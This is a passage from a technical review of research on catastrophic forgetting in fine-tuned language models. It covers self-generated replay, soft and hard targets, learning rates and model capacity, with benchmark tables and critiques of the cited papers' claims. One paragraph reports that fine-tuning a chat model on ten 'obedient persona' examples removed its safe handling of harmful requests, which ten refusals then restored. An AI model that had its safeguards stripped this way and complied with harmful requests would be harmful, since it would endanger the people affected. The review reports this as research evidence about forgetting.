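Sun and colleagues took their downstream data from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of 1,616 language tasks. They used 2,000 examples each of question answering, question writing, sentiment analysis, summarisation and translation. They added 10,000 self-generated dialogues, one for each task example (a replay ratio of 1), and trained for three epochs. In other runs they used no replay, or replaced the dialogues with 10,000 examples from Alpaca or UltraChat, two public sets of synthetic instructions and conversations.

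They did this for instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. Besides the new tasks, they tested the models on mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval), medical text (MedText) and Chinese questions from China's university entrance exam (AGIEval). The results for Llama 3 8B with LoRA were as follows.

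| Training data | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval | MedText | AGIEval | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.8 | 65.6 | 61.1 | 26.3 | 39.0 | 12.2 |
| Tasks only | 65.6 | 64.7 | 46.2 | 21.8 | 25.2 | 46.3 |
| Tasks and UltraChat | 70.1 | 65.3 | 62.7 | 24.5 | 26.4 | 45.9 |
| Tasks and own dialogues | 74.2 | 65.3 | 57.6 | 26.1 | 29.7 | 49.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's GSM8K score by 10.2 points. Mixing in UltraChat reduced the loss to 5.7 points, and mixing in the model's own dialogues reduced it to 1.6 without hurting performance on the new tasks. The advantage over UltraChat was smaller with full fine-tuning, where the GSM8K score fell to 51.5 without replay, 67.4 with UltraChat and 68.2 with the model's own text.

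The method worked most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B. Full fine-tuning on the tasks alone lowered the model's GSM8K score from 82.0 to 74.6, and adding external data from UltraChat lowered it slightly further, to 73.0. When the model's own dialogues were added instead, it scored 82.5.

Sun and colleagues say that SA-SFT gave the best result in 40 of 50 comparisons (five models, five tests and two kinds of fine-tuning). A count of their published scores roughly matches this, with SA-SFT best outright in 37 and tied for best in four. It beat fine-tuning on the tasks alone in 49 comparisons and tied in one.

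Their other main claim, that SA-SFT keeps performance comparable to the original model's, has clear exceptions. In eight of the 50 comparisons, the model ended more than 5 points below its original score. Llama 3 8B fell from 39.0 to about 30 on AGIEval with either kind of fine-tuning. The two Llama 2 models did worst on IFEval. The 13-billion-parameter version dropped from 46.0 to 24.8 with full fine-tuning, though it dropped to 2.2 without replay.

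A model's own text beat UltraChat in 39 of 50 comparisons, tied in three and lost in eight. One of the losses was on IFEval for Llama 3 8B with LoRA, where UltraChat scored 5 points higher. The average advantage over UltraChat was 5.0 points on IFEval, 3.3 on GSM8K, 1.9 on AGIEval, 0.6 on MedText and 0.3 on MMLU. Fine-tuning on the tasks alone never reduced MMLU by more than 2.7 points, so replay had little forgetting to prevent on that test.

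The small differences deserve little weight. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score of 74 has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of problems alone, and the published tables don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The Llama 3 8B results also seem to contain a copying error, because the GSM8K and IFEval scores are identical in three settings: 58.4 for full fine-tuning with Alpaca, 55.3 for LoRA with Alpaca, and 41.1 for a run that froze the bottom layers. Comparisons with the Alpaca and frozen-layer baselines are therefore unreliable for this model.

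SA-SFT had the best or joint-best score on the new tasks in eight of ten settings. Qwen with LoRA was the main exception, scoring 49.8 with its own dialogues and 53.2 without replay.

### How much to replay, and when forgetting happens

Sun and colleagues also varied the replay ratio. More replay generally raised the GSM8K score, whether the text came from the model or from UltraChat, and the model's own text gave a higher score at every ratio. But performance on the new tasks dropped sharply when the ratio exceeded 1.25. They recommend a ratio of 1 as the best compromise.

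The SA-SFT experiments also measured Llama 3 8B's GSM8K accuracy at checkpoints saved every 40 steps, up to step 240. Accuracy stayed almost flat with the model's own dialogues and declined steadily without replay. With UltraChat, it was lower and less stable than with the model's own dialogues. Adding MathInstruct, a public set of mathematics problems, helped only a little.

The most surprising curve came from mixing in GSM8K's own training set, which might seem like ideal replay data because its problems come from the same source as the test problems. Accuracy dropped sharply, then recovered slowly, and was still below its starting point at step 240. Llama 3 8B could already solve most such problems in its own way, but people wrote the solutions in the training set. With hard targets, training therefore pulled the model towards the human solutions from the first update, which lowered its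 accuracy while it adapted.

The curves exaggerate the benefit of replay. In the one-to-one mixtures, half of each batch was replay text, so after the same number of steps, the model without replay had trained on twice as many downstream examples. This doesn't affect the comparison between the model's own dialogues and UltraChat, because both were mixed in at the same ratio.

### Dialogues from other models

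A model's own text might prevent forgetting simply because it is good text. To test this, Sun and colleagues had five other models write dialogues for Llama 3 8B and repeated the LoRA experiment with each set.

| Source of the dialogues | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval | AGIEval | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 65.6 | 64.7 | 46.2 | 25.2 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (the model itself) | 74.2 | 65.3 | 57.6 | 29.7 | 49.5 |
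| Llama 3 70B | 72.8 | 63.1 | 60.8 | 29.2 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | 60.8 | 55.9 | 26.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.4 | 62.5 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 44.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.8 | 61.0 | 53.6 | 26.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.3 | 60.3 | 54.3 | 25.6 | 49.5 |

Qwen 2.5 7B is better at GSM8K than Llama 3 8B, yet replaying its dialogues left Llama 3 with a lower GSM8K score than no replay. Dialogues from Llama 2 7B did far more damage. Text from every other model raised IFEval scores but lowered MMLU scores. The quality of the text evidently doesn't explain these results.

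Sun and colleagues conclude that a model should train on dialogues it generated itself, but the results for Llama 3 70B make this less certain. Dialogues from Llama 3 70B led to a GSM8K score only 1.4 points lower than the model's own dialogues did, a difference that could easily be chance, and to a higher IFEval score. The two Llama 3 models probably had similar training, so text from a closely related model may be nearly as good as the model's own.

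Changing the generator changed the questions as well as the answers. The Llama 2 models received the prompt about everyday life, so their dialogues may have done badly partly because of their subjects. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, kept the questions fixed and varied only the answers. Llama 3 70B wrote 100,000 questions by Magpie's method and was then fine-tuned on a mixture with 17% medical data. It averaged 39.00 on four general tests before fine-tuning. Afterwards it averaged 38.81 with its own unfiltered answers, 39.06 with the best of several of its own answers, and 39.21 with the best answers from a group of models that also included GPT-4 and Qwen 2.5 72B.

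Answers from other models did no harm here, which is weak evidence against the idea that replay works only in the model's own style. The evidence is weak because there was so little forgetting to prevent. Ding and Wang trained for a single epoch at a tenth of the learning rate SA-SFT used for full fine-tuning, and Evol-Instruct, a public dataset, also scored 38.81.

### Taking the mathematics out

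The dialogues might protect GSM8K scores because some contain mathematics. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o label 2,000 dialogues from each of two models. Mathematics, logic and code made up 5% of the dialogues from Llama 3 8B and 11% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. They then removed every dialogue with one of these labels, kept the corpus at 10,000 dialogues, and repeated the LoRA runs.

| GSM8K score | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
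|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| Tasks only | 65.6 | 77.7 |
| Tasks and all dialogues | 74.2 | 82.1 |
| Tasks and dialogues without mathematics, logic or code | 73.7 | 82.3 |

Removing the mathematics from the replayed text made no measurable difference. Replay can therefore protect a skill that doesn't appear in the replayed text, at least when the skill is school arithmetic. This may not hold for harder problems. In the experiments with synthetic news articles described above, a KL penalty on unrelated text recovered only a small part of the performance that Qwen 2.5 7B had lost on hard mathematics.

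Training a model on its own text can also make it worse. In the Crescent experiments, Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Magpie dialogues alone, and its GSM8K score fell from 75.9 to 72.0. Magpie dialogues about mathematics lowered it to 66.6, perhaps because many contained only general talk about the subject and no problem to solve. The score was 73.0 after training on mathematics problems that the model had answered once each, and 77.6 when the answer used was the most common of five. The SA-SFT experiments never trained a model on the self-dialogues alone, so these may have caused some of the forgetting that remained.

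### Does unfamiliar style cause the damage?

Sun and colleagues consider two explanations for their results. One is that the dialogues contain the skills the model would otherwise lose. The other is that any text in a style familiar to the model reduces the large updates that an unfamiliar style causes. They favour the second because removing the mathematics made no difference. *RAFT* (2026) explains forgetting the same way and addresses it with Yang and colleagues' rewriting method, adding a similarity check to catch changes of meaning.

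Ruling out the first explanation does not establish the second, because the dialogues could also preserve habits such as working through a problem in steps, or prevent changes to weights that many skills share. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on the same content in several styles and compare how much it forgets each time, but Sun and colleagues did not run one.

Their mathematical argument does not settle the matter either. It divides the downstream gradient into a part that changes style and a part that changes content,

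$$g_{\text{task}} \approx g_{\text{style}} + g_{\text{content}},$$

and assumes that the two are at right angles. The experiments never identify these directions or measure how large each part is. The argument then approximates forgetting, the rise in loss $R$ on the pretraining data, as

$$\Delta_{\text{forget}} \approx -\eta\,\Big\langle \nabla R(\omega_0),\ \sum_{t} g_{\text{task}}(\omega_t)\Big\rangle,$$

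where $\omega_0$ stands for the starting weights and $\eta$ for the learning rate. The accompanying text says that forgetting occurs when the inner product is positive. But the minus sign means that a positive inner product lowers the old loss, so forgetting requires a negative one. A later equation drops the minus sign.

That slip is easy to fix. A harder problem is that if $R$ is the loss on the reference model's own distribution, its gradient at the start is exactly zero, so the formula predicts no forgetting at all. For real pretraining data the gradient should still be small, so most forgetting would come from the second-order terms, which the argument bounds but does not analyse.

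The argument for replay has a similar gap. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data is the model's own text, the average gradient is

$$g_{\text{mix}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,g_{\text{task}} + \varepsilon\,g_{\text{self}}.$$

Sun and colleagues argue that the model's own text has no style gradient, so mixing it in multiplies the style part of the gradient by $1-\varepsilon$ and preserves the content part. But when the text is a faithful sample from the model, its average gradient is zero in every direction, so both parts shrink equally. In their experiments $\varepsilon$ was one half, which halves the downstream data's contribution to each step. Three epochs over twice as much data take twice as many steps, so the total contribution stays the same, and by this reasoning replay should not help.

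The argument leaves out the fact that, once the weights have moved, replay pulls them back towards the original model. This pull explains the benefit of replay without any distinction between style and content.

A style effect may still exist. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simplified model with separate components for style and meaning. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's correct answers shifts the style component towards the teacher's style. If the model starts with no preference between styles, reinforcement learning on its own answers leaves that component at exactly zero.

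*CapTrack* (2026) also found, in real models, that the strongest behavioural change after fine-tuning was in style and level of detail, with shorter answers and fewer sentences. But instruction fine-tuning also reduced knowledge scores by 4.3% for Llama models and 11.3% for Gemma models, mostly because of lower scores in mathematics and code, while Qwen models remained stable.

Shorter answers could lower a mathematics score, because a model that skips the working makes more mistakes. The prompt's format also has a large effect. In the Crescent experiments, the original Llama 3 8B scored 34.5 on GSM8K with no worked examples in the prompt and 75.8 with five. The weights were the same, so the 41-point gap did not come from a difference in knowledge. A 10-point drop after fine-tuning on sentiment labels and summaries could likewise be mostly a change in how the model answers.

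A model can also give text a low probability for reasons other than unfamiliar style. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports a common finding that high-loss text is the main cause of forgetting, and notes that new names, facts and vocabulary also produce high loss. Its remedy is to lower the learning rate when the loss is high. SA-SFT's experiments used one learning rate schedule for full fine-tuning and one for LoRA, so it is unclear how much forgetting smaller learning rates would have prevented without replay.

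### Hidden knowledge and lost knowledge

There is better evidence for the more general claim that a model can appear to lose a skill in tests while keeping the knowledge behind it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists several studies that attribute forgetting to weaker instruction following or to a model misidentifying the task.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call such losses spurious forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on ten examples that gave it an absolutely obedient persona, and the share of harmful requests it handled safely fell from 100% to zero. They then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful requests and trained the damaged model on the ten pairs, which brought the share back to about 99%. Ten refusals could hardly have taught the model safety from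 scratch, so most of what it needed to respond safely must have survived the first fine-tuning.

A second experiment tested this with facts the model could not have learned elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then taught it facts about 20,000 new people, and its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. After this training ended, they retrained the model on half of the old questions, and it answered 96% of the other half correctly. The retraining data did not contain those answers, so the model had kept them.

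In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced this kind of loss to a shared change in the model's internal representations. They pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, drawing each group's cities, employers and other attributes from a separate list. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose attributes all came from B's list. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

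The collapse happened because training on each new fact shifted the representations of all facts in the same direction, towards the answers on B's list. The facts about A remained distinct from one another, but the model now favoured the wrong set of answers. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained. That decline came from changes specific to each fact, and continued training did not reverse it.

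They found a similar effect in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Removing the strongest single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random direction of equal size did not. The style explanation lacks this kind of test. The direction here led towards a group of answers rather than a way of writing, so the experiment doesn't confirm that style is responsible, but it does show that a feature common to all the new examples can cause most of the early damage.

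*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports the same order of events in transformers trained on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning on text that lacked some of the grammar's rules quickly suppressed the models' use of those rules, but the internal representations behind this behaviour deteriorated only after much longer training.

If the damage to GSM8K scores was mostly a shared shift of this kind, dialogues about any subject could have counteracted it, which would explain why removing the mathematics changed nothing. Individual facts are harder to preserve with generated text. On the invented biographies, Zheng and colleagues measured 11% accuracy on the old questions without replay, 77% when they replayed a fifth of the real old data, and 19% with LAMOL, which replays generated samples. Fewer than a fifth of LAMOL's samples passed checks for format, duplication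 and agreement with the real data, and the model had made up many of the rest. A chat model can write a useful dialogue about cooking without recalling specific facts, but a replayed question about someone's birthday preserves the right date only if the model generates it correctly.

Zheng and colleagues propose freezing the bottom layers when no old data is available, and doing so raised accuracy on the biographies to 44%. Freezing was less dependable in the SA-SFT experiments. After full fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 57.7 on GSM8K with the bottom six layers frozen, 74.6 with no layers frozen, and 82.5 with no layers frozen and the model's own dialogues included in the training data.

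## Unprompted samples, the choice of loss and the limit set by model size

SA-SFT generates its dialogues from a chat template, so they represent how a model converses, but most of what a model learned in pretraining was not conversation. Marek and colleagues therefore sample with no prompt and try to preserve the whole distribution of pretraining text. In their experiments, the model's own samples protected old behaviour about as well as real pretraining data, unless the model was too small to hold both the new material and the old. The source of the replay text mattered much more with hard targets than with soft ones.

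### Sampling from a start token

The reference model generates each sample from a single start token, at temperature 1, until the text reaches a fixed length. The samples should cover the topics in the pretraining data in roughly their original proportions. The method also works with weak models because they don't have to follow a prompt.

At each fine-tuning step, most of their runs combine a batch of downstream data with a separate replay batch, which is a quarter of the size by default. The replay loss is weighted by $\lambda$ and uses either hard or soft targets, which are equal on average when the reference model wrote the text.

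In the runs with small models, each dataset has its own start token instead of an ordinary BOS token. If both datasets shared one, a model fine-tuned on the second would have no basis for predicting which kind of text was about to begin, and its loss on the old data would rise even if it had forgotten nothing. Using separate tokens is a reasonable correction to the measurement, but it also makes the problem easier, because the first token marks the text as old or new and the model can learn to behave differently in each case. A developer who downloads a chat model has only the ordinary BOS token, which doesn't make this distinction.

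*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a sequence of tasks, in which the model generates 300 samples from a one-token prompt before each new task. Sampling uses a temperature of 1.5 and a top-p of 0.9, so the replay text comes from an altered version of the model's distribution.

### From toy tasks to mathematical text

The four-task experiment described earlier used a transformer with 2 million parameters. Every task used short lines in the same form as "add 3 4 7 | 5 8 9 = 0 9 3 6". By the fourth task, the replayed sums came from a model that had been trained on generated sums during the second and third tasks. Errors could build up over repeated rounds of generation and training, but with problems this simple the model's accuracy on the old tasks did not fall.

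In a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text from Nemotron-CC-Math. They made several passes over the mathematical text and stopped when the loss on held-out mathematics began to rise. To limit forgetting, they used a low learning rate and a replay weight of 10.

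With plain fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well, but its loss on web text rose. Soft targets gave the least forgetting, whether the replay text was real FineWeb-Edu data or the model's own samples, and hard targets did only slightly worse. Because the real data was available for comparison, this experiment directly tests whether samples can replace pretraining data. But each curve comes from a single training run, so the small gap between soft and hard targets could be due to chance.

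### Source and loss in a chat model

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, could still write text like its pretraining data after instruction tuning, not just chat replies. When Marek and colleagues gave it only its beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, its first samples included the title of a clinical trial, a passage on the history of Cinderella, and Python code that began by importing numerical libraries.

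They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Verilog is probably rare in Llama's training data. The model learned to write the code for a circuit from a description of it. They measured learning as the share of tokens the model predicted correctly in held-out examples, and forgetting as the fall in its average accuracy on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, three tests of general knowledge and science.

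Marek and colleagues tried two replay corpora: the model's own samples and, as a substitute, OLMo 3's open data. They used both kinds of target with each corpus.

| Replay text | Soft targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's own BOS samples | Almost no forgetting | Less effective than soft targets |
| OLMo 3 data | Almost no forgetting | More forgetting than with no replay |

This fits the gradients in the three-token example. With soft targets, the OLMo text only supplies contexts, but with hard targets it pulls Llama towards a second new distribution in addition to Verilog. Marek and colleagues suggest the same explanation. For Llama's own samples, they attribute the difference between soft and hard targets to noise from single tokens in small batches.

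The source of the replay text therefore matters mainly when the text's own tokens are the training targets. A developer who can run the frozen model during training can use soft targets on public text, with no need to generate a corpus. A developer without enough memory for a second model can use hard targets, but should then train on text that the model itself generated beforehand. OLMo 3's data covers a wide range of subjects, so the result may not hold for a narrower public corpus.

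External text with hard targets does not always do harm. In the SA-SFT runs on Llama 3 8B, UltraChat reduced forgetting, though usually by less than the model's own dialogues did.

The three tests are a poor measure of whether the model still behaves well as an assistant. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three other chat models on new facts. Without replay, MMLU scores fell by an average of only 0.4 points, while scores on four tests that require written answers fell by an average of 35. Replaying BOS samples reduced the average drop across all five tests from 28.1 points to 9.2, and replaying the models' own answers to instructions reduced it to 2.4.

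### Can samples beat the original data?

Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) had already tested BOS samples as replay in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, using only hard targets. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a base model with a public pretraining corpus, on a large set of worked mathematics problems and kept the number of training steps equal across mixtures.

| Training data | Common sense | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | AGIEval | Average | GSM8K (new skill) |
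|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.4 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 17.7 | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics only | 40.9 | 23.1 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Mathematics and real pretraining data | 46.7 | 23.0 | 10.7 | 18.6 | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| Mathematics and own BOS samples | 47.0 | 23.3 | 23.2 | 19.5 | 28.2 | 29.3 |

Almost all of the apparent advantage in retention from using the model's own samples instead of its original training data comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the gap is 12.5 points. On the other three measures, the gap is less than one point. MMLU has four options per question, so scores of 23 or 24 are no better than guessing and cannot reveal forgetting.

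The comparison also favours the samples because their row is the best of four amounts of replay, half as much generated text as mathematics, while the real data was mixed in at a ratio of one to one. With equal amounts, the samples gave an average of 27.4 and a GSM8K score of 26.0, still better than real data, especially on the new skill. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that raw pretraining text is too noisy. Web pages contain many tokens that no model could predict, and with hard targets each of them produces a large gradient. Marek and colleagues found no such advantage over real data in their 205-million-parameter run, so OLMo's result may depend on the corpus or the test.

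Other variations were informative too:

- Generated text amounting to only a tenth of the mathematics data gave an average of 27.6 and a GSM8K score of 28.4. Twice as much generated text as mathematics gave 27.8 and 22.5, so the extra replay mostly cost the model new learning.
- Temperatures from 0.6 to 1.2 gave averages between 26.9 and 27.4, so altered sampling did no visible damage here, though broad accuracy tests would probably not detect the loss of rare words.
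- When the model answered the mathematics questions itself and trained on those answers as well as the correct ones, it averaged 25.1 and scored 19.7 on GSM8K. A model that starts at 1.6 writes mostly wrong solutions, which then compete with the right ones.
- Unlike in Marek and colleagues' small model, LoRA preserved the old skills well, with an average of 28.2, the same as the samples, but it reached only 20.2 on GSM8K.

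Bansal and Sanghavi also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on medical questions. Such models write out long chains of reasoning and often stop to correct themselves with the word "Wait". Fine-tuning alone reduced these corrections on medical tests from 4.9 per answer to 2.4, while replaying BOS samples kept them at 4.2. The samples often contained "Wait", even though the model generated them without being given a question.

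The average medical score rose from 41.6 to 48.1 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 52.5 with replay, perhaps because replay preserved the model's ability to check its own reasoning. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the score fell from 45.0 to 35.8 without replay and rose to 51.7 with it. AIME has few problems, so the rise above the original score is weak evidence of improvement. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, replay recovered only 1 of the 5.6 points lost with ordinary fine-tuning.

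### When the model has no spare room

Replay trains the model to keep its old behaviour but doesn't increase its capacity to store new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters would hold at most 3 megabytes. Pretraining reaches the lowest loss for a given amount of computation at about 7 to 20 tokens per parameter. But developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train it on many more, in some cases as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

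Marek and colleagues tested how much a small model can learn by training a small transformer from scratch on various mixtures of English and Spanish until the loss stopped falling. A larger share of Spanish improved the model's Spanish and worsened its English. No mixture gave a low loss in both languages. The runs trace a frontier that shows the lowest Spanish loss the model can reach for each level of English loss.

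They then fine-tuned two pretrained models on Spanish, using soft targets on self-generated text. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had 6 million parameters and was pretrained on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter. Every improvement in its Spanish made its English worse, and $\lambda$ only controlled the trade-off between the two.

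The total loss, $L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}}$, explains why no replay weight could help. For a model on the frontier, reducing the new loss by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the total only if the old loss rises by less than $\delta/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, a reduction of 0.1 in the Spanish loss lowers the total only if the English loss rises by less than 0.01. Raising $\lambda$ makes the model stop sooner. A model that starts away from the frontier can lower its Spanish loss without raising its English loss until it reaches the frontier.

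In a wider set of runs, Marek and colleagues varied the replay weight and fine-tuned each model until it reached a fixed Spanish loss or had made 100 passes over the data. Every model reached the target loss with weak replay but forgot a great deal of English. Strong replay reduced forgetting in the small and heavily pretrained models, but they never reached the target.

The heavily pretrained model starts with better English, so it may still be the better English model after some forgetting. In another comparison, Marek and colleagues removed this difference by pretraining models of different sizes to the same English loss, and the larger models still forgot less. Larger models also forgot less when training moved from web text to mathematics, although soft targets on real pretraining data reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did.

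### Full models or fragile ones

A heavily pretrained model might forget more for reasons other than limited capacity. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2 to 3 points lower on several tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before tuning. OLMo-7B showed no such reversal, but at 3 trillion tokens it had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model.

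Those results fit the capacity explanation, but another of their experiments suggests a different cause. When they added random noise to the weights of small models, the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Noise contains nothing to learn, so competition for capacity cannot explain the damage. Longer pretraining evidently made the weights more fragile.

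The number of tokens may not be the direct cause of this fragility. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tracked the fragility of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, through pretraining. It stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the developers lowered the rate near the end. Forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. This timing is hard to explain if the cause is a model gradually running out of capacity, though the evidence comes from observing one finished training run.

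Fragility cannot fully explain the English and Spanish results, because small models trained from scratch on both languages also failed to learn both well. Fragility and limited capacity are harder to separate in the fine-tuning runs. A model that fails to reach its target in 100 passes may lack capacity, or training may fail to use the capacity it has. Marek and colleagues acknowledge that they use model size and pretraining loss as proxies instead of measuring how much information a model contains.

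It is also unclear how close larger models are to this limit. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, which is between the two extremes in the Spanish experiment. The 1-billion-parameter Llama had enough capacity to learn Verilog with almost no measured forgetting, but a much larger body of new facts might not fit.

### Why slow training forgets less

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models to the same English loss and fine-tuned them to the same Spanish loss at different learning rates. Lower fine-tuning rates caused less forgetting, with or without replay. Higher pretraining learning rates also reduced later forgetting, which agrees with the findings on SmolLM3.

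Rofin and colleagues confirmed the effect of the learning rate in fine-tuning on four models of about a billion parameters. At the same training loss, models trained at lower rates had kept more of their general abilities. Their explanation is that a longer step changes the model's internal representations in proportion to its length, while the reduction in loss grows more slowly and can eventually reverse.

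A simple quadratic approximation shows the size of this effect. If the gradient has length $G$ and the loss has curvature $h$ in that direction, a step at learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta G$ and lowers the loss by

$$\eta G^2\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta h\right).$$

The distance moved per unit of progress is therefore proportional to $1/(1-\eta h/2)$. This factor is 1.05 for $\eta h = 0.1$, 2 for $\eta h = 1$, and 10 for $\eta h = 1.8$. A run with a high learning rate moves much further for the same progress, and some of that movement disturbs old abilities. The learning rate $\eta$ and the curvature $h$ enter only as a product, so a rate that would be harmless elsewhere causes forgetting where the loss is sharply curved.

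The formula also predicts diminishing returns from lowering the learning rate. Going from $\eta h = 0.1$ to 0.05 lowers the factor only from 1.05 to 1.03 but doubles the number of steps. Marek and colleagues found this pattern below a certain rate, where the rate multiplied by the number of steps was constant and lowering the rate lengthened training without further reducing forgetting.

### What slow training costs, and how replay avoids the cost

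With a fixed amount of training, a low learning rate can leave the new task only partly learned. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 learned facts about invented authors. A low rate reduced the average drop in general test scores from 9.6 points to 1.5, but accuracy on the new facts fell from 83.5 to 65.8. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern.

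Reducing forgetting sometimes sacrifices little of the gain on a new task. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 for two passes over each of several new tasks. On tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the gain by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier performance. On questions from the American bar exam, however, the model gained only 7.3 points when forgetting was limited to 3 points, compared with 23.3 when it could forget 9.9. A third pass at a low learning rate did not fully close the gap. The learning rate had similar effects in the 14-billion-parameter version, and they conclude that limited capacity alone does not explain forgetting.

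Given these results, the proper baseline for any replay method is fine-tuning at a well-chosen learning rate. Comparing replay with fine-tuning at a needlessly high rate will exaggerate the benefit of replay.

Replay makes it possible to keep the high learning rate, because it pulls the model back towards its old behaviour, so later steps can undo the damage from a large one. Marek and colleagues tested this in the English and Spanish setting with the form of replay that needs the least compute, putting both kinds of text in one batch and using hard targets throughout. At a high learning rate, the model reached the target Spanish loss much sooner and avoided most of the forgetting that this rate otherwise caused. A developer who needs generated text must also allow time to produce it, because the model writes slowly, one token after another.

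A changing learning rate can achieve something similar without replay. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proves that, for plain gradient descent under certain smoothness conditions, one step raises the old loss by at most

$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L,$$

where $L$ is the current loss on the new data and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Its method sets $\eta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, so training starts slowly and speeds up as the new data becomes familiar. Qwen3 reached 83.3 on the invented authors this way, and its average on the general tests did not fall.

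Nobody has compared this schedule with BOS replay on the same models. The evidence that replay permits fast training comes from models with 6 million parameters, and most of Marek and colleagues' other experiments trained models of at most 46 million parameters on a single new task. A longer sequence of tasks would be a harder test, because each task uses some of the model's spare capacity, which replay cannot restore.

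## Whose answers to replay in a chat model: the InstructReplay experiments

BOS samples resemble web pages, articles and code, but people give chat models requests. Shi and colleagues therefore replay the model's own answers to ordinary requests, a method they call InstructReplay. It prevented most of the damage that learning new facts otherwise did to their chat models. The choice of prompts and the source of the answers both mattered more than whether the targets were hard or soft.

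### Forgetting how to write a full answer

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three small chat models: SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Phi-4-mini. In one run, each model learned facts from technical documents about energy and engineering. In a separate run, it learned facts from biomedical articles published after the models' release. Each training set had 9,600 questions, with answers averaging about 30 tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning had the following effects, averaged over the six runs.

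| Test | Change in score (points) | Median answer before (words) | Median answer after (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.4 | none written | none written |

The models had begun to answer everything in the style of their training data. One IFEval prompt asks for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. SmolLM3 originally wrote a 155-word letter. After learning the biomedical facts, it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which is not a letter and starts with a capital.

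Many of these failures involve the format of the response rather than its length. On IFEval, the pass rate fell by 55 points for instructions that require a format, such as sections or a list, but by only 11 points for instructions that set a length. On BIG-Bench Hard, the scoring program could not find an answer in 45% of the responses, up from 6%. Among the responses it could read, 64% were correct, down from 76%, so unreadable answers probably explain much but not all of the loss.

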